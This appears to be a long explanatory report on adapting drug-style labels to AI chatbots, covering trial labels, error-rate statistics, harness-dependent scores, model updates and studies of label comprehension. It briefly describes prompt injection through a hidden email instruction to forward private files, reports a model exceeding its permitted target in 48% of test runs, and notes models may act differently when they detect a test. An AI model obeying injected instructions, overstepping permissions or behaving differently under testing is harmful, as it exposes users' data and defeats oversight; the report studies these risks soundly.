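Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 fields into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. Developers can also keep using the Duke and CHAI templates voluntarily. Contract terms will probably work for a large hospital chain, which can switch suppliers if one refuses. HTI-1 gave small rural hospitals the same fields as large chains, but a small hospital negotiating its own contract has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask for.

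Hospitals will also need their own records of how each tool performs. A Medicare pilot in six states is an example of what can be learned from such records. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest. These figures are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The developer could not have printed them on a label before launch, because they depended on how clinicians handled the requests the AI had not approved.

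## What would a Drug Facts label for a chatbot say?

A Drug Facts label for a chatbot could give useful warnings, but its sections on active ingredient, uses and directions would tell the reader very little. Warnings mostly depend on the reader's own situation, so they work almost as well for software as for ibuprofen. The other sections depend on a known amount of a substance having a known effect, and a chatbot has no equivalent.

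### A trial label for ChatGPT

The table fills in each heading for ChatGPT running on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It is only an illustration, and neither OpenAI nor any regulator has endorsed it. Most entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The purpose and uses come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The directions come from its announcement of the next version, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

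| Heading | Its job on a drug | Nearest content for ChatGPT | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Facts (title) | Shows where the official panel begins | "AI Facts", with the model and version | Yes |
| Active ingredient | Names what produces the effect, and how much there is | A model that OpenAI trained on "diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information | No |
| Purpose | Gives the type of drug | General assistant; OpenAI promotes it for using a computer, browsing, coding, science and professional work | Barely, because it is so broad |
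| Uses | Lists every permitted use | OpenAI gives examples, such as online forms, calendars, research and email drafts | No, because examples set no limit |
| Do not use | Rules some people out | Harmful requests that OpenAI wants the model to handle safely, such as help with fraud | Yes, with different content |
| Ask a doctor before use if you have | Picks out risky conditions | OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and, for teenagers, eating disorders | Yes |
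| Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you are | Warns of interactions | Plugins, through which OpenAI lets the model act in other services | Partly |
| When using this product | Describes side effects and things to avoid | OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break after long use | Yes |
| Stop use and ask a doctor if | Lists signs of trouble | OpenAI designs the model to point struggling teenagers toward parents, counselors and others | Yes |
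| Keep out of reach of children | Protects children | OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18 and gives parents controls | Yes, if someone independent sets the age |
| Directions | Sets the dose | OpenAI mentions usage limits, but as an allowance | No |
| Other information | Covers storage | OpenAI published the card on September 3 and revised it up to September 29 | Yes, for dates |
| Inactive ingredients | Lists everything else | Safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI adds around the model | No, because they change the effect |
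| Questions or comments? | Gives a telephone number | A contact for reporting harm | Yes |

Almost every warning in the third column describes something OpenAI does, whereas a warning on a medicine tells the reader what to do. Somebody would have to rewrite these entries for users, as FDA did with the prescribing information for naloxone.

The label's writers would find most of their material in a small part of OpenAI's system card. The card has about three pages on health and hallucinations combined, and about 50 on alignment (whether the model does what people intend) and how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

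The label would also need a version number and a date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. In between, the company published a separate card for two related models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A label that named only ChatGPT would be like a drug label that named only "painkiller". The date matters even for a single model. OpenAI set up the test behind GPT-6 Astra's health scores wrongly, and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

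### Ingredients that don't predict the effect

Drug labels name the active ingredient and its amount because together they predict the effect. A 200 mg tablet of ibuprofen does much the same thing whether it is Advil or a store brand. The label is useful even if nobody knows exactly how the drug works, because researchers have measured what a given dose does. Ghassemi pointed out to MIT News that doctors rely on acetaminophen even though its mechanism is not fully understood.

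The obvious equivalents for AI are the training data and the parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. Neither has this kind of measured relationship with how the model behaves. A user who knows that a model has a trillion parameters can't work out how often it will recommend the wrong dose of a medicine.

Developers don't disclose much about either. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic has not published the parameter count, architecture or training data of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* discloses slightly more about an older model. It says the training data came from the public internet, outside partners, and users, trainers and researchers, but doesn't say what the data contained.

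Full disclosure would not solve the problem, as Anthropic's newest models show. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Mythos is for organizations that apply for access and have a beneficial purpose in those fields. A drug-style label would list the same active ingredient for both and put the difference between them under "Inactive ingredients", where few people would look for it.

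The model's name is still worth printing because, like "acetaminophen" on a cold remedy, it shows when two products contain the same thing. Many apps are built on models from a few large developers, so someone who checks one chatbot's medical advice with another app may be asking the same model twice, and agreement between the two would then be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### An open list of uses

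Doctors may prescribe a drug "off-label", for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. The term only makes sense because there is a list of approved purposes. No outside body has approved any purpose for ChatGPT, but OpenAI invites people to use it for almost anything, so either every use is off-label or none is, depending on whose approval counts.

OpenAI's launch examples for GPT-6 Astra show the model searching for a pediatrician, hunting for an apartment and filling in Form 1040, the main US income tax return. A mistake in the tax return could cost the user money and lead to a penalty, while a mistake in the apartment search might only waste an afternoon. A Drug Facts label would list all these examples under "Uses", where they would look equally safe.

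Nsoesie and Ghassemi's proposal for health care addresses this most directly. Ghassemi told MIT News that a label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time and place are informative for a model that predicts one outcome, because if it was trained on one hospital's patients before Covid-19, it may do worse at another hospital afterward. They help less with a model that can do many tasks, so she wants its label to separate "approved usage" from "unapproved usage".

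Ghassemi gave the example of a model that its developer has tested for reading doctors' notes and suggesting billing codes. The label could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. It would also warn against using the model to decide which patients see a specialist, even though the model would produce an answer. Ghassemi wants someone to validate such claims before a hospital uses the model, and suggests that agencies of the US health department could be involved.

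This could work well in a hospital, which gives the model a particular job and can forbid others. The Duke label suits Sepsis Watch because that system has one task. For a chatbot at home, the list of unapproved uses would be endless, so the label would need a default such as "not tested for anything else". That warning would be accurate, but it would cover much of what people do with ChatGPT every day, and they would soon learn to ignore it.

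A more practical label would drop the idea of approval and make a short statement about each of a fixed set of subjects where mistakes can cause serious harm, like the 12 in the federal bill H.R. 8094. But someone would still have to decide how well a chatbot must perform before its label could call it suitable for health questions. The bill leaves that decision to the label's reader, whereas FDA makes it for drugs.

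### Directions without a dose

The directions on Advil depend on a unit, the 200 mg tablet. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent. Hours and messages are easy to count, but neither indicates the danger very well. Someone could ask for recipes every evening for a year without harm, then be harmed by one answer about mixing medicines.

ChatGPT's usage limits can't serve as the label's equivalent of a maximum daily dose. No drug company could present a maximum dose as something customers will want to get the most out of, but OpenAI presents its usage limits that way and advertises that its new models let people do more within them.

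Break reminders, such as those that California's SB 243 requires for minors and OpenAI gives teenagers, are a little closer to a maximum dose, but users can dismiss them and keep chatting. To set a real maximum, researchers would have to measure how the risk of harm rises with use, and for whom.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that associate the way models behave with emotional dependence, over-reliance and weaker critical thinking. These associations are a reason to ask about safe limits on use, but they do not show where those limits would be. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, for example, in which case a limit on hours might do little for them.

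Directions can still include advice that isn't about quantity. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse, on average, when they received instructions over several messages instead of all at once. A sensible direction would be to put the whole request in one message. The drop may be smaller in newer models, so a developer should repeat the experiment before printing this advice. A direction for students might be to ask for help with the reasoning before asking for the answer. Researchers could test such advice, unlike an invented daily limit, by checking whether people who follow it get better results.

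### Interactions with other software

People who use a chatbot need to know what else it can reach, just as people who take ibuprofen need to know what other drugs they are taking. Each connection makes the chatbot more useful but also gives it another way to cause problems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser, run code and read files from services such as Google Drive.

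The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the chatbot might read. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. A chatbot that can only read email might produce a strange summary, but one that can also open files and send messages might forward the files.

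OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks in its automated tests, up from 96.23%. The share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. But a user's risk also depends on how many attacks the chatbot encounters. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 19%. Users can't know how many attacks their chatbot will encounter, so the percentage would not help them much on a label.

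Listing the dangerous combinations would not work either. With 20 services, there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations, and the services change all the time. Drug companies handle a milder form of this problem partly by naming classes of drugs instead of every product. An AI label could similarly name kinds of access: reading private files, reading material written by strangers, sending messages, and spending money. If a chatbot had all four, a user could see that and turn one off.

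A medicine label can also refer the reader to a pharmacist. At large employers, security staff can fill this role for office software. A person who connects ChatGPT to their own email and bank account has no one in that role, though they could perhaps ask ChatGPT itself.

### The warnings that carry over

The warnings are where the drug format is most useful. The following draft shows what they might look like for a chatbot. Its wording is illustrative, and nobody has tested it on users:

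- Do not use in place of calling 911 in an emergency.
- Ask a doctor or pharmacist before you start, stop or change a medicine because of an answer.
- Before you connect your email, files or bank account, check what the chatbot will be able to do with them.
- Stop and talk to someone you trust if you are thinking of harming yourself, or if people close to you are worried about how you use the chatbot.
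- If you are under 18, use only the version for teenagers, and tell a parent or another adult if a conversation upsets you.
- To report harm, contact the company or the regulator at this number.

A reader can act on each line without knowing how the model works, but even plain instructions need testing to see whether people follow them correctly. In FDA's own naloxone study, calling 911 immediately was the step that most often went wrong.

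The "Do not use" section needs different content for a chatbot because a chatbot can refuse requests. Ibuprofen works on anyone who swallows it, including people who should not take it. Anthropic's safeguards prevent Claude Fable 5.1 from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They mainly protect other people from the user, and they work whether or not the user has read about them. The section should instead list tasks the chatbot will perform even though a mistake could badly hurt the user.

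The "stop" warnings also overlap with what the software is meant to do. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a 2025 update that was supposed to help ChatGPT recognize distress and guide people toward support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, which would leave 20–35% of them. A printed warning could serve as a backup when the chatbot fails to recognize distress.

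A warning label would be a weak backup for some of the people most at risk. Someone whose delusions the chatbot has been encouraging may not recognize themselves in a warning about delusions. The Advil label has the same problem with slurred speech, a sign of stroke that other people may notice first. That is a good reason to write some of these warnings for relatives and friends, and to put them where those people will see them.

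An age limit would probably be the easiest line to print on a chatbot label, but it would be harder to make informative. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies stricter rules on matters such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, the model did better than its predecessor in all six categories for teenagers. OpenAI warns that these results do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

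In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The group had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A model can be better than the last one and still not be good enough for a 14-year-old. Whoever sets an age limit has to decide whether the model is good enough, and a developer that would lose customers to the limit is not the best judge. For Advil, by contrast, FDA has to agree that the product is suitable from age 12.

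A contact for reporting harm is easy to add, but someone has to collect the reports and act on them. Ghassemi told MIT News that approved drugs have monitoring systems that can pick up a problem after release, such as many users developing the same allergy, and that AI models largely lack this kind of long-term monitoring. OpenAI makes some use of complaints; the hallucination tests it reports for GPT-6 Astra include cases that users had flagged. But a company that hears only from its own users can't tell whether people are having the same trouble with its competitors' chatbots, so the reports should also go to a public body.

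### Putting scores on the label

These warnings, like the notices in the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, would not help anyone choose between two chatbots. Two published designs add numbers, an idea they borrow from food labels.

In *Nutrition Facts, Drug Facts, and Model Facts*, Zhu, Cukier and Richardson (2024) combine the layout of a food label with the uses and warnings of a drug label. They work on gun violence in Maryland and wanted a label that people affected by a predictive model could read in a few minutes. Their one-page label has the same name as the Duke label, Model Facts, but is a separate design. It has sections for the model's application, accuracy, demographics and warnings. The demographics section gives each group's share of the test data and the model's accuracy for that group.

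Zhu and colleagues tried the label on a tool that one police department used to identify people at very high risk of involvement in gun violence. A published evaluation of the tool on 237,232 people reported a high AUC of 0.939 but gave no breakdown by race, sex or age, so they colored those boxes red. They also warn on the label that the tool relies on criminal history and may therefore repeat biases in past policing, which the missing figures might have revealed. A fixed format makes such omissions obvious, whereas readers can easily miss them in a long article.

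Their other example shows how hard the numbers are to read. It is a model that predicts whether someone will die by firearm suicide within a year of a handgun transaction. Its AUC is 0.8, which sounds respectable, but its F1 score is only 0.067. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real cases that it catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

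F1 can never be lower than both *P* and *R*, so at least one of them must be 6.7% or less. Either nearly all the alarms are false or the model misses nearly all the suicides. Few members of the public would work that out from the label. Zhu and colleagues accept that readers would need some education and that researchers should test the design on people first. (They also make a slip that shows how confusing these measures are. They write that a model that puts everyone in the majority group would have a high AUC. It would have high accuracy, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.)

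A chatbot has no single prediction to score in this way, and Zhu and colleagues leave language models to future work. ImpactBench, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities published in October 2026, scores how chatbots treat people across psychological, physical and social matters. For example, a model gets credit for helping a student reason toward an answer and loses it for doing the homework. The results appear on a public website as "AI nutrition labels".

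Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned expert advice and existing tests into 809 measures of desirable or harmful behavior. For each measure, one AI model played a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another AI model judged the result. They tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, six per measure for each model. The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations that tested for it, but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of evaluations that tested for harm.

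The second figure is alarming, but it comes from scenarios that gave simulated users adversarial goals, so it does not show that chatbots harm people in nearly half of their conversations. The researchers checked how much pressure those users put on the model. No real person took part, so despite its name, ImpactBench measures how models behave, and the researchers infer the likely impact on humans from earlier research.

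The automated judge is reasonably reliable. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked outside experts to review a sample of its verdicts, the majority agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. They also report a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.667, implying that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. But the experts disagreed with about one verdict in six, so a small gap between two chatbots' scores is not a good reason for a family to choose one over the other.

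ImpactBench improves on a label written by the developer because its testers are independent and parents can filter the rankings to see how models behave with teenagers. It could supply evidence for the age line, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media would fill in differently. But an average over hundreds of behaviors isn't enough, because a chatbot could score well overall by being an excellent tutor and still respond badly to a suicidal teenager. A serious failure like that should appear as a warning, however good the average is. Parents would also have to know that the website exists, whereas Advil's warnings are printed on the box.

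## Which limits of an AI system does a fixed label leave out?

A label for an AI system can be correct in every line and still mislead the reader. An average can hide the tasks the system does badly, and a score may hold only under the test's conditions. Some dangerous failures are too rare for testers to have seen, and the developer may replace the model soon after writing the label. A better label would help a good deal with averages and test conditions but much less with rare failures and replaced models, so someone has to keep checking the system after its release.

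### An average that fits nobody

Suppose that 90% of the requests people make to a chatbot are easy and it gets 2% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 40% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 1.8% + 4% = 5.8%

A label giving the error rate as 5.8% would be accurate, yet no request has a 5.8% chance of going wrong. Someone with an easy question would overestimate the risk almost threefold, while someone with a hard one would expect a 5.8% risk when the true rate is 40%.

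The average also depends on what each person asks. Someone whose requests are half easy and half hard would get wrong answers 21% of the time from the same chatbot with the same label.

A model's average error rate can improve while its error rate on hard requests gets worse. If one request in ten is hard, and a new version makes errors on 1% of easy requests and 45% of hard ones, its overall error rate falls to 5.4%. A shopper comparing the two labels would pick the new version, even though it is worse at the hard requests, which the old version already handled badly.

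A model's scores can differ widely between environments. The Decoder describes a test, run with Duke University, of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, in game-like environments. With hand-built supporting software, the model scored 97.1% in a known environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The average, about 49%, would be a badly wrong forecast for either.

Drug labels handle variation by grouping people by something they know about themselves, such as their age. An AI label could group tasks in the same way and give separate error rates for, say, summarizing a letter and checking a dose of medicine. This works as long as users can tell which entry applies. Most people know when they are asking about their health, but they may not know that a question about two medicines together is much harder for the model than a question about one. For differences like that, a range such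 as "2% to 40%, depending on the question" would at least warn users that the error rate varies, but they still wouldn't know where in the range their question falls.

Separate entries also need more testing. With 1,000 test requests, a developer can measure an overall error rate of 5.8% to within about 1.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the developer divides those requests among 12 subjects, the number in the federal bill H.R. 8094, each subject gets about 83, and the margin grows to about 5 points. An entry of 5.8% could then reflect a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Making all twelve entries as precise as the overall rate would take 12,000 requests. A computer can mark that many answers easily, but answers that a doctor has to mark are expensive.

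### The same alarm in two hospitals

The sepsis model in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alert for 80% of patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it raises no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis. Now suppose a second hospital buys the model, and its patients are much sicker, with 20% developing sepsis instead of 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 2% develop sepsis | 20% develop sepsis |
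|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those with sepsis) | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts (10% of those without) | 98 | 80 |
| All alerts | 114 | 240 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 67% |
| Share of patients without an alert who have sepsis | 0.5% | 5.3% |

In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients with the condition, then

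share of alerts that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The same model's alerts are far more reliable at the second hospital than at the first. The absence of an alert is very reassuring at the first hospital, but at the second, about one patient in 19 without an alert has sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals, even though the calculation holds them constant, so printing only those two figures may not be safer. For instance, one hospital may have more severe cases, which are easier to detect. Sendak and colleagues add that researchers often test medical models on whatever data is easy to obtain, and not on patients like those the model will serve.

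A label for professionals could include a small version of this table, showing the share of correct alerts at several levels of risk. A hospital knows roughly how many of its patients develop sepsis, so it could find the right column. A person using a symptom checker at home usually doesn't know how common a disease is among people with the same symptoms. A printed figure would be of little use to them, so the developer would have to build the calculation into the software, using the person's age and symptoms.

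### Twelve scores for one model

For general-purpose models, the test conditions include the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one setup and 70.3% in another in November 2026.

The difference comes from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that determines which tools a model can reach and what it retains between requests. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, has a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations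 so that earlier work is still available.

ARC Prize had already run the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of "reasoning effort", which sets how much the model reasons before it acts. It published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
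| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A company could truthfully put any of these twelve numbers in a box marked "score". OpenAI put 99.9% in its launch announcement. A reader who knew one of the numbers could not guess the others, since in the standard harness the model did worse with low effort than with none.

The setup also changes the apparent gap between two products. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it by more than 20 points in the standard harness but by 2.5 points with adapters, where a buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper of the two.

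OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this a few months earlier, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model with the company's own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, while ARC Prize defended a common setup as the fair way to compare companies.

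Both have a point. The standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter result is probably closer to what a customer wants to know, if the customer's app uses those features.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with the conditions labeled, an improvement that an AI label could copy. However, someone shortening the information can easily drop the conditions. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. A label that copied only that number would leave out the 70.3%.

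Printing every combination would not be practical either. The twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on a single test cost about $360,000 in total. A labeling rule could instead require developers to test the consumer app with its default settings and print those settings beside the score. FDA similarly judges a drug at the dose on its label. The rule would give ordinary users the most relevant score, but a company that builds its own product on the model would still have to run its own tests.

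### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose that testers give a chatbot 1,000 requests of a dangerous kind and it handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

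When 1,000 tests produce no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.3% on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If people make a million requests of this kind a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and would still fail about 100 times a day.

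| Tests, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A score of 0% on a label means little without the number of tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Even ten attempts without a failure would be good evidence of improvement, since a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 times. But it would take about 300 attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

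The rule of three also sets too low an upper limit on the failure rate for most real tests, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users do. If the 1,000 requests are variations on 50 basic scenarios and the model tends to handle all variations of a scenario the same way, the testers have closer to 50 tests, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Hostile users raise the rate further because they look for the failure on purpose and can repeat and share any wording that works. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

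Drug trials have the same problem with rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has a particular severe reaction, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people take the drug after approval, up to 1,000 of them could have the reaction. Monitoring after approval is important because trials are too small to find the rarest harms.

In principle, chatbot developers could find rare failures much faster than drug companies can. Someone has to examine about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000. That means 30,000 patients for a drug, but only 3% of one day's conversations for a chatbot with a million uses a day.

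An AI system's failures can be harder to recognize than a drug's side effects. A patient whose skin blisters after taking a tablet will probably see a doctor, who may suspect the drug. A person who gets plausible but wrong advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for years, and nothing in the conversation would look unusual to a reviewer. Many users would also object to strangers reading their conversations, so a developer would probably rely on other software to search them, which also makes mistakes.

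A label can describe the evidence better than most AI disclosures do now. Instead of "0%", it could read "no failures in 1,000 tests; up to 3 in 1,000 possible". It could also list what nobody tested, such as conversations that last for hours or languages other than English. A parent who reads that the developer tested only short conversations would have good reason to worry about a teenager who talks to the chatbot all evening. But a label can't list failures that nobody has thought of. Developers need to monitor real use to find them, and a public body needs the authority to demand a change.

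### When the model changes under the label

In its 1999 rule, FDA observed that most, if not all, drugs go through at least one major label revision every six years. It argued that a six-year deadline would therefore add little cost for the products given that long to comply, because their manufacturers would be redesigning the labels anyway. When a company revises a drug label, the drug itself has usually stayed the same. The ibuprofen in a tablet made this year is chemically identical to the ibuprofen people took decades ago, and everything researchers have learned about it since still applies.

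AI developers quickly change the product itself. Google had shipped four of its fast, cheap Flash models in 106 days when Fortune (2026) wrote about them in September. The Gemini 4 series followed, and Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

A company can sell several models side by side, so four releases don't mean that a user's chatbot changed four times. But at least one of these models replaced another in a consumer product. In ARC Prize's table, the results for Gemini 4 Argon are dated October 13. By November 19, Gemini 4 Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). A label written for the app in mid-October could have been out of date in a little over five weeks, even though the app's name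 stayed the same.

Switching from one model to another can change performance on a particular task more than the overall scores indicate. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Neon scored 61 and the related model Carbon scored 60. On one test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% and Carbon scored 28.4%, both at high effort. Neon scored only 28.0% on that test at extra-high effort, the setting used for its overall score of 61. A person who relies on the app to read charts would care far more about these differences in visual reasoning than about one point on the overall index.

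A newer model can also be worse at something that matters. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness Mowshowitz thought models no longer had. This is one reviewer's judgment, though Mowshowitz also found that most other users' feedback was negative. The article also quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored four times as high on alignment as the previous best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting. Both descriptions may be accurate for different kinds of work, but a label written for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier could not have included either.

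Any chatbot label should show the version and the date so that a careful reader can notice when the label is old. A stronger rule would make the label expire when the developer changes the model, and the developer could not put the new model in the app until it had filled in a new label. The rule would also have to cover changes to filters and built-in instructions, which can alter a chatbot's behavior even if the model's name stays the same.

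Developers can rerun automated tests within days, but testing a label's wording on people takes longer. FDA's main comprehension study for naloxone took longer than Google DeepMind needed to release four models. A practical label would therefore separate warnings that rarely change from information that changes with each model. Warnings such as "do not use in place of calling 911" apply to nearly every version, so researchers could test them on people once and keep the wording. Developers would show the error rates and the list of untested uses on a screen in the app and update them with the model.

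People would still have to learn that something had changed, and regular users rarely reread a label. They also rely on their own experience, which goes out of date in the same way. Someone who has found a chatbot's tax answers reliable after months of checking has tested a model that may no longer be there. A short notice in the app on the day of the change would reach more of these users than a revised label, particularly if it listed the tasks on which the new model does worse. Developers have little reason to volunteer that information. According to Willison, Google's announcement of Neon left out Argon, and its chart of the Gemini 4 models compared Neon only with Carbon and Hydrogen. People who had been using Argon in the Gemini app could not tell from that chart how their new model differed.

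## Do people understand AI systems better from a short label?

People work faster and argue better from a short AI card than from a longer report, and most prefer the card. There is much less evidence that a label helps them choose the right AI system or use one safely. Researchers have mostly asked whether people like a label, feel they understand it or trust the product more, and a person can answer yes to all three while misunderstanding the important point.

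### A card against a report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a card with a fuller report on the same AI system. The card describes the system's purpose, benefits, data, accuracy and risks, lists ways to reduce those risks, and ends with contacts for reporting a problem. It has no headings like "Directions" or "Stop use".

The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public matched to the US population by age, sex and race. Each person considered two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognizes faces and a car park camera that reads license plates. They had the card for one and the report for the other, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words about each system. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system, while members of the public wrote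 to the people running it to thank them or ask them to remove it.

Two researchers graded every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They looked at whether the email explained the system's real use, made a clear recommendation, covered risks and ways to reduce them, and was easy to follow. To get a 3, an email had to include at least two risks and two ways to reduce them. The researchers agreed on 85% of the grades and settled the rest by discussion.

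| Group | Grade with report | Grade with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card raised the average grade by at least a point in every group. Members of the public with the card outscored compliance experts with the report, although the two groups wrote slightly different emails.

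The grades measure how well people argued, which is not quite the same as how well they understood. There was no right decision about either system, and the rubric had no separate mark for getting the facts right. Someone who misread the checkout's accuracy could still earn a good grade for a clear email with enough risks in it. The card also puts risks and remedies together in one table, and the graders were looking for exactly those two things. Part of the improvement may come from having a convenient list to copy. (The graders had also worked on the study themselves, and might sometimes have recognized the card's phrasing.)

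People read the report and wrote their email in under ten minutes on average, so the report was much shorter than a 200-page system card. A short card might have a larger advantage over a real system card, but it would also have to leave out far more.

Not everyone liked the card's brevity. One member of the public complained that a filled-in box was no use without an explanation of what it meant. People who advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who recommended it, perhaps because they needed more detail to support an objection. An early version also scored at a reading level for 16- and 17-year-olds, well above the average American adult's. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards should replace detailed reports.

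### Liking a label and feeling informed

Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023) tested shorter and longer model cards on non-experts in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*. Participants found the longer cards less understandable, according to Bogucka and colleagues, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Both results are participants' impressions. A card can seem easy to understand because its author left out the difficult part, and a developer who wants to look trustworthy has a reason to lengthen the card even if that makes it harder to understand.

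The AI practitioners interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) all doubted that an analyst without expertise would understand a model card or know what to do with the information. They also thought the standard card had too much text to skim.

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners about color-graded labels for image-recognition models. The labels resemble the energy labels on European washing machines and show how a model trades accuracy against resource use. Interviewees found them easier to take in than research papers, model cards and other reports on the same kind of model, though some misunderstood parts of the labels.

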